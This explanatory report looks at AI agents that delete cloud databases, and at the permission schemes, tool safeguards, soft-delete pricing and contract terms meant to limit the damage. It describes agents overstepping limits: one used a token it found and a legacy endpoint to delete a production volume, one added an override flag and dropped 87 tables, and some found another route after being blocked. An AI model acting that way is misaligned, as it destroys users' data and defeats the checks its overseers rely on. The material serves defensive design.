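Google Cloud customers can also stop MCP tools from changing production resources, according to Google Cloud's *Prevent read-write MCP tool use*. On both clouds, this protection applies only if the customer writes the rule.

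### Why people grant too much

Parkinson and colleagues use a coding agent connected to GitHub to illustrate a drawback of narrow scopes. With a classic token, the agent can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can access. Summarising the open issues in one repository requires only two tools, both read-only, so a narrow token would be enough. But the next task may be to fix a failing build, which involves writing code, and the one after may concern a different repository. Each time, the user has to stop and grant more access.

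People avoid these interruptions by granting many permissions at once. One vendor reported that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Those users weren't necessarily careless, since most of the requests may have been reasonable. But prompts that users nearly always approve prevent few mistakes.

Salomon and colleagues describe a team of three developers who had turned their prompts off altogether. They recommend interrupting people only when an action has serious consequences. For that team, they suggest read-only access to production by default, temporary write access on request, and separate authorisation before any command that creates, alters or drops a production table.

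*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly recommends that an agent's permissions change as its task does. Under its recommendations, those who build and deploy agents set these permissions, while cloud platforms mainly provide isolated environments for agents to run in. But a company deploying an agent can choose only from the scopes the provider offers, and Railway doesn't offer a token limited to domains.

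Some researchers want software to determine an agent's permissions. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) observes that companies usually give an agent one fixed set of permissions for every task, and proposes three layers instead: a maximum for the agent's role, a narrower set for the current task, and a ban on dangerous combinations. The paper includes 600 sample tasks for testing such systems, each labelled with the permissions it needs, out of a possible 15. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* argues that this approach will keep working as agents become more capable, because an agent can't misuse a credential it never received.

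Withholding credentials from an agent helps only if the software withholds the right ones. A request to "fix the staging deployment" doesn't reveal whether the repair will involve deleting a volume. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that task descriptions can be ambiguous, and argues that researchers should measure how often such software wrongly refuses a request and how much it burdens users, as well as how many attacks it prevents. If it often refused legitimate work, users would go back to using the account token.

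### Permissions that widen on request

Parkinson and colleagues propose "elastic least privilege", in which an agent starts with little access and pays for more out of a budget:

1. The agent's owner sets a small baseline and an outer limit, and the organisation's security team lists actions and combinations that are always forbidden.
2. When the agent needs more than the baseline, it asks a separate program, the issuer, which shows it the price.
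3. The issuer grants the access for a limited time. In the authors' example, permission to read lasts at most 60 minutes and permission to write at most 20.
4. The agent pays for every minute it holds the extra access, so it has a reason to give the access back early.
5. The agent returns to its baseline when the time or the budget runs out.

The price per minute is the sum of the weights of the permissions held, times a multiplier. Reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administration 9. The multiplier rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination, such as access to untrusted input, access to private data and a way to publish or change something. The multiplier is 1.5 if the agent has one of these three and 3 if it has two, and the issuer refuses to grant the third. Repeated requests raise the price further.

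Suppose an agent that has read public issues has to repair a build. Reading the code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Write access to a public repository adds the second risky element, so reading and writing together use (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. An agent that requests both at the start and holds them for 20 minutes uses 240 units. One that reads for 14 minutes, adds write access for six and then returns its access uses 93.

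These figures come from a simulation that used illustrative numbers. Nobody has yet tested whether agents respond to how much of their budget each action uses. They might ignore it, or save budget by leaving the task unfinished. The issuer's limits would hold in either case, but the hoped-for reduction in interruptions depends partly on agents choosing plans that use less of the budget.

A budget also gives little protection against a quick deletion. At a multiplier of 1.5, nine seconds of administrative access would use about 2 of the 600 units in the example budget. Parkinson and colleagues accept this, and recommend forbidding irreversible actions or requiring approval for each one. Their guarantees hold only if every credential the agent can use comes from the issuer. A token left in an unrelated file, as at PocketOS, would bypass the system.

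### Correct permissions, wrong target

Even a scope that grants only the permissions a task needs can allow a harmful deletion. An agent that deletes cancelled orders needs permission to delete rows from the orders table. If the agent leaves out the condition that selects cancelled orders, the same permission lets it delete every order. In Kaya and colleagues' experiment, a restricted login prevented losses only where it blocked the command that agents misused.

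The DataTalks.Club deletion shows the same problem with whole resources. Grigorev had asked the agent to remove duplicate servers, so it needed permission to delete servers. The duplicates and the originals were in the same AWS account, and a credential limited only by type of action would have let the agent delete both. Separate accounts for the two projects would have kept the agent from accessing the course platform.

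## Commands, interfaces and database copies built for agents

An agent with permission to delete things can delete the wrong one, so some providers and toolmakers are changing the commands, interfaces and databases that agents use. They also have a commercial reason, because agents now create most new databases on some services.

### How many databases agents create

In May 2025, Databricks, a data and AI company, announced that it would buy Neon. Agents had created over 80% of Neon's databases, according to internal figures in the announcement, which Gilbane, a technology news site, summarised. Databricks' *State of AI Agents* (2026) shows how quickly this happened:

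| Share that agents created on Neon | October 2023 | October 2024 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Databases | 0.1% | 27% | 80% |
| Branches | 0.1% | 18% | 97% |

*How agentic software development will change databases*, by Pandis, Shamgunov and Xin, gives a similar figure for Lakebase, the database service that Databricks built on Neon's technology. Agents create about four times as many databases there as people do, or about 80% of the total. If all these counts use the same definition, agents' share rose steeply until the spring of 2025 and then levelled off.

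They may not use the same definition. According to CRN's *Databricks $1B Neon Buy To Build World’s ‘Best Postgres’ Tech, CEOs Explain*, Databricks' chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, described the 2025 figure as databases "spun up by code, not humans". That description would include databases created by ordinary scripts. In its methodology, Databricks explains how it measures product use but not how it tells an agent from a script. In its list of key findings, it also omits the reference to Neon and says that agents build 80% of databases, which reads like a claim about the whole industry.

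These are counts of new databases, many of them tiny. Pandis and colleagues report that for about half of the applications agents build on Lakebase, the database does less than ten seconds of computing in its lifetime. Suppose a company has kept its orders in one database since 2019, and this year its agents create 99 test databases. Agents then account for all of the company's new databases, but the data it would miss is still in the old one. The counts also don't show how many older databases agents can reach, or how often they delete one by mistake.

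They do show that agents now choose, or fail to choose, the settings for a large number of databases.

### Recognising an agent

In August 2025, a month after Replit's agent deleted Lemkin's data, Prisma (2025) added a check to its command-line tool. The command `prisma migrate reset`, intended for development, deletes everything in a database and rebuilds its structure. It prompts for confirmation unless the caller adds the flag `--force`. The tool now looks for signs that Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Cursor, Aider or Replit is running the command, and if it finds any, it blocks a forced reset until a person consents.

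Burk (2025) explains in *ORM 6.15.0, AI Safety Guardrails for Destructive Commands & More* that the tool examines the environment it runs in. Detectors of this kind usually look for environment variables, which are named values that a program passes to the programs it starts. They can't distinguish an agent that sets no recognisable variable from a person or a script.

There is no settled standard for these variables. Vercel, a web hosting company, publishes a detector that recognises several agents missing from Prisma's 2025 list, including Codex, Devin and Antigravity. Vercel wants every agent to set a variable named `AI_AGENT`, while a rival proposal uses `AGENT`. Another detector, *is-ai-agent 0.5.0*, checks both variables for any of 30 names, some with version numbers attached, and then looks for variables specific to each tool. Vercel's list also includes Replit, where people type commands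 too, so a tool could mistake a person for an agent.

According to the documentation of *agenthint*, a similar detector, detection is "advisory". It is suitable for choices such as hiding progress animations from an agent, but not for deciding what a caller may do.

Even when Prisma's tool recognises an agent, it relies on the agent to report the user's consent. According to Prisma's *reset*, the agent must explain what it is trying to do, warn that the data will be permanently lost, find out whether the database is used in production, and ask the user for consent. If the user agrees, the agent records the consent in an environment variable and runs the command again. Because the tool checks only the variable and not the conversation, an agent that took "just fix it" as consent could set the variable and erase the database. The step probably still prevents some losses, because a model that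 follows the instructions will stop and ask, but Prisma has published no figures.

The announcement also describes the check only for the reset command. The agent that emptied a Supabase database in July 2026 was running in Claude Code, which is on Prisma's list, but it used a different Prisma command.

AWS says it adds the mark to requests from its managed MCP servers on its own side, so a caller can't forge it. Customers who run their own MCP servers have to trust that nobody has altered the code that adds the mark.

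### Removing the dangerous command

Madden argues that better warnings won't solve the problem, because agents treat them as obstacles. When a warning stops a command and nobody is at the keyboard, the error message often names the flag that overrides it, such as `--accept-data-loss`. An agent trying to finish without an error may add the flag. Madden uses this to explain how an agent asked to change one field ended up dropping 87 tables. Older versions of Prisma even suggested a reset when they could not interpret a database's state.

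The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show that agents ignore warnings in general. No agent broke the code freeze in Kaya and colleagues' experiment, although the task gave them little reason to. Madden describes a narrower problem, in which a warning comes with instructions for getting past it.

Prisma's MCP server used to offer agents a tool that ran the reset command with `--force`, according to Prisma's description of the server. Prisma removed the tool in July 2026 (Prisma, 2026). An agent can still run the reset from the command line, where it has to pass the consent check.

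Prisma 8, which Madden presented later that month, has no reset command. The developer keeps a description of the database's intended structure, and a command named `db update` changes a development database to match it. If a change would destroy data and no person is there to confirm it, the command stops and lists the destructive operations. An agent can add the flag `-y` to accept only the listed operations, whereas the old flags accepted any damage the command caused.

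An agent using Prisma could still lose a table's contents by removing the table from the description and running `db update -y`, so Madden goes too far in writing that Prisma "took away the dangerous actions entirely". To empty the whole database this way, the agent would first have to delete the whole description, which a reviewer would probably notice. But an agent working alone can run the update before anyone reviews the change.

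Prisma 8 also has no shadow database, the disposable database that earlier versions empty before each use. The Supabase agent had given Prisma the production database's address as the shadow database's address. According to Prisma's *About the shadow database*, those versions also use it to find differences between the development database and its migrations, such as a column that somebody added by hand.

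People make the Supabase agent's mistake too. In the Railway forum post *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, azarapersi described running a Prisma comparison command with the production database's address where the shadow database's should have been. The command deleted every table in a live business's database. The customer had no backups, and Railway replied that it could not restore the data.

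Prisma 8 works out a migration by comparing two saved descriptions of the database's structure, without connecting to any database, so there is no shadow database address to get wrong. It also stores a marker in each database recording which version of the description that database matches. A migration runs only if the marker shows the version it was written for.

According to Madden, this stops a migration that someone runs with the wrong connection string. It works only if the two databases are at different versions. Staging and production often have the same structure just before a new change, so their markers would match and a migration meant for staging would run on production.

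Prisma 8 can also reject a `DELETE` statement that has no condition, which would empty the table. This check doesn't catch a statement with the wrong condition, and it applies only to statements that pass through Prisma.

New projects get Prisma 8 by default. But it still lacks some features of Prisma 7, so many existing projects may stay on version 7, which has both the reset command and the shadow database.

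### Holding changes for review

Railway's "staged changes" feature collects a customer's edits to a project and shows them as a list of differences. The edits don't take effect until someone deploys them. According to Abdelwahab, the Railway Agent, an assistant in Railway's dashboard and command-line tool, stages every destructive operation for the user to review.

Here, unlike with an ordinary approval prompt, the user reviews a set of changes once instead of approving each command, and the list shows what will happen to the project. At PocketOS, the agent believed that its deletion would affect only staging. A list showing that it would remove a production volume might have alerted Crane.

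In the DataTalks.Club deletion, Grigorev recognised the problem when Terraform began creating far more resources than he expected, but nothing had made the agent wait. Staging the changes for review would have helped at that point. It would have helped with the later command to destroy everything only if he had read a list of the affected resources and noticed the course platform's database.

In July 2026, Madden described a planned Prisma service that would combine a review of database migrations with a trial run. For databases that Prisma hosts, an agent would ask Prisma to run a migration instead of running it itself. The service could first try the migration on a copy of the production database and report whether it worked. It would back up the production database immediately before changing it. The agent would need a token for Prisma's API but no database password, so the protection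 would depend partly on what else the token allowed.

### Interfaces made for agents

Railway also has an MCP server with a fixed list of tools. Abdelwahab writes that because the tools are predefined, "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". That would be true only if none of the tools could do serious harm and the agent had no other way to reach Railway.

An MCP server with only a few tools can still give an agent broad access. AWS made its MCP server generally available in May 2026 with what it calls "a small, fixed set of tools". One of these can call any AWS API (AWS, 2026), and AWS says it has more than 15,000 APIs. An agent can use this tool to delete a database if the customer's permissions allow it.

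In June 2026, AWS began letting agents switch accounts by naming a different profile, or saved set of login details, with each command (AWS, 2026). Developers previously had to stop the session, update their credentials and restart the server. The change saves time, but it weakens the separation between accounts, which is one of the better protections against choosing the wrong target. Separate accounts would not have protected Grigorev's course platform if the agent could have switched to the platform's account by itself. A company can still keep the production profile off the machine where the agent runs.

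AWS also publishes an open-source MCP server that customers run themselves, with an optional policy for blocking chosen operations. In July 2026, AWS (2026) disclosed that if the server failed to load the policy's data at startup, it kept running without the policy. Customers could avoid this by turning on a stricter mode, and the permissions on their credentials still applied. Not running at all would have been the safer default for a safeguard against mistakes.

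Cloudflare, which provides network and computing services for websites, devoted a week of announcements in 2026 to agents. Lu and Wang (2026), in *Building the agentic cloud*, list several that would limit the damage from a mistake:

- Sandboxes give each agent an isolated computer with its own files.
- A proxy can add credentials to an agent's requests after they leave the sandbox, so the code inside never holds the token.
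- Each application that an AI writes can have its own small database, which keeps an error in one application away from the data of the others.
- Customers can limit a token to particular resources.

The proxy would have removed one cause of the PocketOS deletion, because an agent searching the files in such a sandbox would find no token. The agent could still send a harmful request through the proxy unless the customer had set a rule against it. In the same week, Cloudflare introduced a single command-line tool meant to cover its nearly 3,000 API operations, and an assistant that manages a customer's services from the dashboard. Cloudflare is therefore giving agents wider access while isolating them better. Lu and Wang give no figures on mistakes prevented.

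### Why a mistake on a branch is cheap

An agent can also work on a copy of the database. Copying a large database used to take hours and double the storage bill, so developers often tested on a small sample or on the production database. Neon and Lakebase avoid most of that time and expense by making copies, called branches, with copy-on-write, the method Railway uses for its backups.

The database stores data in small blocks called pages. When an agent creates a branch, the system records the moment at which it split from the original, without copying any pages. This takes about as long for a huge database as for a small one. When the agent changes a row on the branch, the system writes a new version of the page containing that row for the branch alone. The branch reads its own version of any page it has changed and shares the rest with the original.

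If an agent changes 2 GB of pages on a branch of a 500 GB database, the branch needs about 2 GB of extra storage. If the agent drops every table on the branch, the original database still has all its pages. The developer can discard the branch and make another without finding a backup or choosing a point in time to restore to, and the application's users notice nothing.

Agents use branches heavily. The average Lakebase project has about ten, according to Pandis and colleagues, and some projects have chains of more than 500, each created from the one before. Databricks' figure of 97% shows that people now create very few of Neon's branches, but not that agents use a branch whenever they could otherwise damage production.

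Branching protects the production database only while the agent is connected to the branch, so the 2025 announcement's claim that "experiments never disturb production" is too broad. The production database has its own address, and an agent that finds it in a settings file can connect to it. Branching also doesn't stop an application from affecting outside systems. If the agent tests a billing program on a branch with real customer records, the program may still charge the customers' cards.

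Work that succeeds on a branch eventually has to reach production, usually when somebody runs the same migration there. The test on the branch will have shown whether the migration drops a table, but the migration may behave differently in production if new data has arrived there since the test.

Branches are also poor backups. On Neon, they belong to the same project as the original database, so deleting the project deletes them all. Using branches makes deletion routine, and an agent that creates and discards ten a day has ten chances a day to delete the wrong one. Providers could reduce this risk by preventing the branch deletion command from deleting the original database.

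### When the old path stays open

Railway had built many of its safeguards before April 2026, but Abdelwahab says the agent at PocketOS "skipped past them" by calling a legacy endpoint, an older address in the API that still accepted the command.

AWS says its own system has the same weakness, because rules based on its marks don't cover an agent that runs shell commands directly. It advises customers to narrow the underlying permissions, which apply whether or not the agent uses the shell, and to consider removing shell access from agents that don't need it. Coding agents usually need it to run tests and install software.

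Prisma has the same problem with direct database connections. If an agent bypasses Prisma 8 and drops a table, the tool can report afterwards that the database structure no longer matches. This check would not catch an agent deleting every row in a table, because that leaves the structure unchanged.

A safe path that agents can bypass may still prevent many mistakes. An agent has no reason to look for another route if the safe one is easier and does the job. Prisma is trying to make the safe path easier by installing instructions for agents in each project and writing error messages that suggest a safe next step. This is likely to work best for ordinary tasks and worst when the safe path blocks an action. Some agents in Kaya and colleagues' experiment found another way after being blocked. None of these companies has published figures on how often agents take the safe path when they could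 bypass it.

Providers therefore have to change the old path too. Railway did this when it extended the 48-hour delay to its API. The delay applies to every caller, including agents that no detector would recognise. Customers didn't have to install or configure anything, and existing scripts could keep sending the same command.

A provider could go further and leave delete permission out of new tokens unless the customer asks for it. Old scripts would keep working with their old tokens, but an agent that found one of those tokens could still use its delete permission. Neither change would affect statements sent through a database connection.

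## Who pays for safer defaults

Railway extended its 48-hour delay to every API deletion without asking customers to do anything. But most of the burden of the delay falls on customers who will never need to restore a volume.

### The costs and where they first fall

Storage is the easiest cost to price. Railway's *Pricing Plans* lists volume storage at $0.15 per GB a month, so keeping a deleted volume for 48 hours costs one cent per GB at the retail price. The provider has to supply the disk space but may charge the customer for it.

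The provider also pays for engineering, and building the deletion delay may be the smaller part of the work. In March 2024 Google Cloud turned on soft delete for Cloud Storage, its service for storing files in containers called buckets. *Managing Cloud Storage soft delete at scale* (Noer and Roth, 2024) describes what Google built around the feature: new measurements of deleted data, a tool that lists the 100 buckets with the largest extra charges, and a script that turns soft delete off wherever the charge passes a chosen threshold. Most of this helps customers predict or avoid the charge rather than recover files.

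Answering a support request about a deleted volume can cost a provider more than storing the volume. In 2023, thiagosydow asked the hosting company Fly.io why two deleted volumes were still on the bill (*Deleted volumes still shows in usage*). Fly.io had soft-deleted them. The charge was about $1, but staff investigated, consulted the billing team and credited the account. On Railway's forum, zunoxi asked staff to purge a 3.8 GB volume that was pending deletion (*Volume usage metric still inflated after redeploy*), and an employee replied that nobody could speed up the 48-hour window. Keeping that volume for 48 hours costs about four cents, surely less than the employee's time.

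Safer defaults also save support work, because customers can undo a soft delete themselves. If GitLab, a software-hosting company, has removed a project from its database, staff must restore a backup of the whole database, replay the changes up to the right moment, extract the project's records and import them again, according to its staff guide *Deleted Project Restoration*. An AWS engineer spent 40 to 60 minutes on a call with Grigorev about his database before an internal team took over.

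Slower automation and broken scripts mostly affect the customer. A deleted volume can block a new deployment by counting towards the account's limit. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a Railway customer wrote that the command-line tool reported a successful deletion and the API returned "true", yet the volume was still there. The 48-hour delay is a likely explanation, though the customer took this for a bug. A script that checks whether the volume is gone would also wrongly report a failure, and an agent might then look for another way to delete it.

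The storage charge can also be noticeable for customers who create and delete volumes all day. At Railway's price, a team whose hourly tests leave 240 GB of deleted volumes in storage would pay an extra $36 a month.

### Who gets the bill for deleted data

Neon says customers can recover a deleted project for seven days and pay no storage or recovery fee during that time. But it charges paying customers $0.20 per GB a month for the change history of a live database. One possible reason is that a deleted project takes up space for only a week, while a busy database produces new history for as long as it runs.

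Snowflake now automatically takes a snapshot before deleting a volume and bills the customer for it, a charge that deletion didn't previously create. The new default excludes volumes attached to jobs, which are tasks that run once and stop, so customers don't pay to keep data that was probably temporary. Replit counts its seven days of database history towards the customer's storage usage. It says customers who need only one restore point a day usually pay less with a shorter history and daily backups.

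Railway appears to charge for a deleted volume until it destroys the data. A Railway employee told zunoxi that billing ends once the volume is fully removed. In an earlier thread, *volume and service pay*, alfy944 asked why deleted services still cost money, and another user replied that customers pay for the volume for two more days.

Railway charges no separate fee for point-in-time recovery, which is optional, but it does charge for uploading and storing the database's log. If a database produces 2 GB of compressed log a day, uploads cost about $3 a month at $0.05 per GB. Storing four weeks of that log costs $0.84 a month at $0.015 per GB. The full copies that recovery also needs would add to both amounts. A shorter window would save little, because most of the cost is for uploads, which are the same however long the log is kept.

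Google Cloud gave customers more than five months to see what soft delete would cost and turn it off before charging for it. According to Google Cloud's *Introducing Cloud Storage soft delete*, the company turned the feature on for both new and existing buckets, kept deleted files for seven days, and charged nothing for this until 31 August 2024. Since then it has billed deleted files at the same rate as live ones. The default is still seven days, according to Google Cloud's *Soft delete*.

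The extra cost is the retention window in months, multiplied by the amount deleted and the monthly price per GB. With a seven-day window, deleting 100,000 GB at $0.02 per GB a month adds 7 ÷ 30.4375 × 100,000 × $0.02, or about $460. If the customer deletes that much in a month and stores 1,000,000 GB, the storage bill rises by 2.3%. Noer and Roth warn of much larger increases for short-lived files. A customer who deletes a file after an hour pays for 169 hours of storage, because the file is kept for seven more days.

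AWS leaves more of the choice to the customer. According to its *Recycle Bin adds support for Amazon EBS Volumes* (2025), customers can recover deleted disks only if they have first created a rule to keep them. They choose how long to keep the disks and pay the full price of a live disk for that time.

AWS doesn't charge for RDS backups until they exceed the total size of the customer's databases in the same region. But AWS's formula for backups of deleted databases counts only the storage of databases that are still running. If a customer has one 100 GB database with 75 GB of backups, the backups are free while the database runs. If the customer deletes the database but keeps the backups, all 75 GB become billable.

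| What the provider keeps | Kept by default? | Who pays for the storage |
|---|---|---|
| Neon: deleted project, 7 days | Yes, except health-data projects | Neon |
| Neon: change history | Yes | Customer on paid plans, Neon on the free plan |
| Snowflake: snapshot of a deleted volume, 7 days | Yes, except for jobs | Customer |
| Replit: production database history, 7 days | Yes | Customer, through storage usage |
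| Railway: deleted volume, 48 hours | Yes, and compulsory | Apparently the customer |
| Google Cloud Storage: deleted files, 7 days | Yes | Customer |
| AWS: deleted disks | No | Customer |
| Amazon RDS: automated backups of a deleted database | No | Customer, above the free allowance |

Only Neon clearly covers the cost of such a default for paying customers. The other providers mostly turn the protection on by default and charge customers for it.

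### When a longer history is worth the price

The following example is illustrative. It uses Neon's actual price, but the database and the loss are invented.

A database that writes 2 GB of changes a day holds 2 GB of history with a one-day window and 14 GB with a seven-day window. At $0.20 per GB, the longer window raises the monthly charge from $0.40 to $2.80, adding $28.80 a year. If losing the data would cost the business $10,000, the longer window pays for itself when the yearly chance that it prevents such a loss is above about 0.29% ($28.80 / $10,000).

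| Changes written per day | Window | Loss it would prevent | Extra cost per year | Break-even yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 GB | 1 day to 7 | $10,000 | $28.80 | 0.29% |
| 2 GB | 1 day to 7 | $200 | $28.80 | 14.4% |
| 50 GB | 1 day to 7 | $10,000 | $720 | 7.2% |
| 2 GB | 7 days to 30 | $10,000 | $110.40 | 1.1% |

The longer recovery window is not worth buying for a hobby project that its owner could rebuild for $200. It may not be worth buying for a busy database either, if the company could regenerate the contents from another source. The charge depends on how much the database writes, not on its size, so a small database that an agent rewrites all day can cost more to protect than a large archive.

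The percentage in the last column refers to the chance that the longer window saves important data, not the chance that an agent destroys it. A seven-day window helps only if somebody notices the mistake after the first day and before the end of the seventh, and no other copy exists. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of destroying important data in a given year, somebody notices 10% of such mistakes during those six days, and no other copy exists in half of those cases. The chance that the longer window saves the data is then 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.50, or 0.25%. The window's expected benefit is $25 a year, slightly less than its cost. If somebody noticed 20% of mistakes during those six days, the benefit would be $50 and the window would be worth buying.

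Nobody has measured these probabilities, and a small change in a guess can reverse the answer. A business that could not survive a $10,000 loss should be willing to pay more than the expected benefit, as people do when they insure a house.

Neon's *Which managed Postgres providers include point-in-time recovery without charging extra* recommends keeping a one-day recovery window for customers who only need to undo accidents from the last day, and suggests snapshots at $0.09 per GB a month for longer retention. This is sensible if customers know how quickly they notice mistakes, but few will have checked. Neon, which competes with Supabase, puts Supabase's seven-day recovery add-on at about $100 a month. At that price, the add-on would break even if it prevented a $10,000 loss that had a 12% chance of happening each year. Supabase's paid plans already include daily backups, so the add-on would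 often save less than a day's work.

For a provider choosing a default, the calculation covers many customers instead of one. If 10,000 customers like the one in the first row paid for the longer window, they would spend a total of $288,000 a year. Together they would save money if the window prevented at least 29 losses of $10,000 in that year. Most of them would get nothing back that year, and neither they nor the provider could predict which ones would benefit.

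### Provider-held backups as insurance

Grigorev recovered his data from a snapshot he could not see, and Crane may have recovered his from one of Railway's offsite disaster backups. Such copies have no listed price or written terms. Customers presumably pay for them through the provider's ordinary prices, but they can't check what is backed up, buy more coverage or insist that the provider restore their data.

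Customers also can't predict whether Railway will recover their data. Railway restored PocketOS's volume, but it had earlier told antjanlaban, after the same API call, that the data was gone. In May 2026, after the PocketOS recovery, muckenhammer-create asked in *Production Data Loss* whether Railway had any infrastructure-level copy of a replaced volume. The reply was that backups were opt-in and that there was "no path forward" if the customer had wiped the volume instead of deleting it. Abdelwahab had said that Railway's disaster backups were for hardware failure, natural disasters and data-centre failure, so they may not cover a customer's own mistake.

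Getting help to recover lost data can also cost money. Grigorev's support upgrade added about 10% to his AWS bill, according to his newsletter, alexeyondata. The snapshot itself was free, but he had to pay for access to someone who could look for it. Railway also sells faster support, offering Business Class Support as an add-on to its Pro plan and including it with Enterprise.

Providers have reasons not to promise these copies to customers. A backup designed for rebuilding a data centre may be a slow and expensive way to recover one volume, as GitLab's procedure suggests. A promise would also commit the provider to keeping data that some customers want erased. And it could create moral hazard, where people take less care because somebody else covers the loss. Grigorev had relied on untested backups, so the worry is reasonable. But customers who don't know about provider-held backups can't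 be taking risks because of them, and they gain nothing from the secrecy.

A provider that already keeps copies of deleted data can make them dependable for customers by stating how long it keeps them and letting customers restore them. Neon does this for deleted projects at no charge, and Google Cloud does it for deleted files at a published price.

### What Grigorev saved and what he spent

Sharing one setup between his two projects saved Grigorev $5 to $10 a month. The support surcharge alone exceeds that saving on any AWS bill above $100 a month. He has not published how much he pays AWS, so the net result is unknown.

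He also pays for new precautions. Every night, an automated process builds a new database from the latest backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, and runs a simple query to check that the database works. It then stops the database, so he pays for storage but not computing, and deletes the previous day's copy. He keeps more backups in separate file storage. These measures cost more than deletion protection, which needs no second copy of the data.

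If losing the platform would have cost $10,000, separate infrastructure at $120 a year was worth buying as long as it reduced the yearly chance of that loss by at least 1.2 percentage points. Grigorev expected the automated backups to survive, so he would have underestimated the risk even if he had done this calculation, whereas AWS knew exactly what the request would delete.

### The cheapest cost avoider

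The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi offered a way to think about such cases in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that accident law should try to minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way is to place the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the losses it prevents. In a 1972 article, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff asked instead which party is best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of preventing them and act on the comparison.

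The argument is about efficiency rather than blame. Even if a customer was careless, it may be cheaper for society if the provider prevents the loss.

Providers have the strongest claim to being the cheapest avoider when whole resources are deleted. Railway protected every customer by changing one API call, at a cost of a cent per GB deleted. Otherwise, each customer would have to learn how deletion works and arrange a separate copy. To use invented numbers again, if that took each customer half an hour of a developer's time at $50 an hour, 10,000 customers would spend $250,000 worth of time. A provider also sees all its customers' accidents. Railway's staff had already dealt with antjanlaban's loss when PocketOS's agent made the same call, but Crane had no easy way to learn about that loss.

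This reasoning is weaker for changes inside a database. The cost of keeping history rises with every write, and the provider can't tell whether a table contains customer orders or test data. The customer knows what the data is worth, so they can choose better than the provider between one day of history and thirty, as long as the price and the risk are clear.

Toolmakers can sometimes stop a mistake before it happens, which avoids the outage as well as the data loss. Prisma could remove the reset tool from its MCP server with far less effort than its users would need to recover from a reset. But a toolmaker controls only its own product, and the agent at PocketOS sent its request directly to Railway. Replit is unusual because it both makes the agent and supplies the database, so it could separate development from production for its customers without anyone else's cooperation.

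A model developer could reduce mistakes on every provider's service at once, so even an expensive improvement in caution is worthwhile if it works. But training can't supply facts missing from the task, and users can reject good advice, as Grigorev did when the model suggested separating the projects. If developers had to pay for every deletion, they might make their models ask for approval so often that users turned the prompts off.

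Customers can take some precautions that nobody else can. Only Crane could have removed an unneeded token from his files, and only Grigorev could decide that two projects belonged in separate accounts. These steps take little effort for somebody who knows the danger, but Crane did not know how much his token could do. On Calabresi and Hirschoff's version of the test, a customer who doesn't know about a risk is in a poor position to weigh it, while the provider that designed the token can limit its permissions or explain what they allow.

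The test therefore assigns different losses to different parties. It favours making providers responsible for keeping deleted resources recoverable, toolmakers for the destructive commands they include, and customers for deciding how much extra history to keep. Model developers' responsibility is harder to determine, because nobody knows how much it would cost them to reduce mistakes by a given amount.

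### Do careful customers subsidise careless ones?

Customers who already keep good backups can object that a safer default makes them pay for other people's carelessness. Instaclustr, a managed database service owned by the storage company NetApp, already kept its customers' backups for seven days. Google's soft delete default would have kept the expired copies for another seven days at extra cost, so from 28 August 2024, a few days before Google began charging, NetApp turned it off for all the buckets it managed.

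Even a careful customer can misjudge which protections overlap. NetApp was probably right that the second week added little for ordinary recovery, but soft delete also protects the backup files themselves from deletion, which NetApp's backups can't do. An agent with access to one of the backup buckets could now permanently delete the files in it.

The objection is also reasonable for large temporary files. Terra, a biomedical research platform that stores its users' data on Google Cloud, warns them that soft delete may bring unexpected costs if they often produce large intermediate files. Users can't purge those files early once they're deleted. Noer and Roth accept that the protection is unlikely to be worth the money for data a customer can easily regenerate.

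How much one customer subsidises another depends on the billing. Neon stores deleted projects for free, so customers who never delete one by mistake help pay for those who do. Google charges in proportion to what each customer deletes and lets customers opt out, so a careful company's main cost is the time spent changing the setting. At $50 an hour, 35 minutes of work would use up the $28.80 that a customer could save by refusing the longer window in the earlier example. Railway's customers can't opt out of the 48-hour delay, but most of them pay only a few cents for it.

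Careful customers presumably already help pay for disaster backups they may never use and for staff who search for other people's lost data. They may also be less protected than they believe, as Grigorev was. A modest charge for a safer default is easier to defend if it replaces some of that hidden spending, but no provider has published figures that would show whether it does.

Letting customers opt out answers most of the remaining objection, but an agent may be able to opt out too. Google limits this danger by fixing a file's retention period when the file is deleted. If an agent deletes a bucket's files and then turns soft delete off, the files stay recoverable until that period ends, but files it deletes after turning soft delete off are not recoverable. To prevent this, a company can set an organisation-wide rule requiring a particular retention period and give its agents credentials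 that don't let them change it.

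## Who bears the loss under contracts and law

A customer who loses data to an agent's mistake could try to recover the loss from the provider, the company that made the agent, or an insurer. Standard contracts block most such claims, and the European laws that come closest to helping such customers mainly protect consumers.

### Every valid call counts as the customer's

Cloud providers divide security work with their customers under what they call the shared responsibility model. The provider is responsible for the buildings, hardware and software that run the service, and the customer for its own data, settings and credentials. On Amazon RDS, for example, AWS updates the operating system, while the customer decides who may delete the database.

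The contracts assign losses according to this division of work. Under the AWS Customer Agreement, last updated in June 2026, customers are responsible for all activity in their accounts, "regardless of whether the activities are authorized by you", unless AWS caused it by breaching the agreement. The clause mentions the customer's "agents", a word that lawyers used for human representatives long before AI. It hardly matters whether the word includes software, because the clause covers all activity in the account.

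Supabase's *Terms of service* (July 2025) make customers solely responsible for any use of their credentials, "with or without Customer's knowledge or consent". Railway's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* (January 2026) also makes the customer liable for all uses of the access Railway provides. Crane did not know that his agent had found a token or what the token could do, but under these contracts his company would still be responsible for the deletion.

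Providers have a good reason for this rule. They can't see who or what is using a valid token, and without the rule a customer could delete a database, regret it and blame an agent. But the rule settles whose command it was, and the contracts don't address whether the provider should have destroyed the data immediately.

All three contracts also make customers responsible for backups. Under Railway's, the service is not meant to be the only place where customers keep their data, so a customer who relies entirely on Railway's own backups has less protection than the contract assumes. Under Fly.io's terms, the company has no duty to back up customer data, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms.

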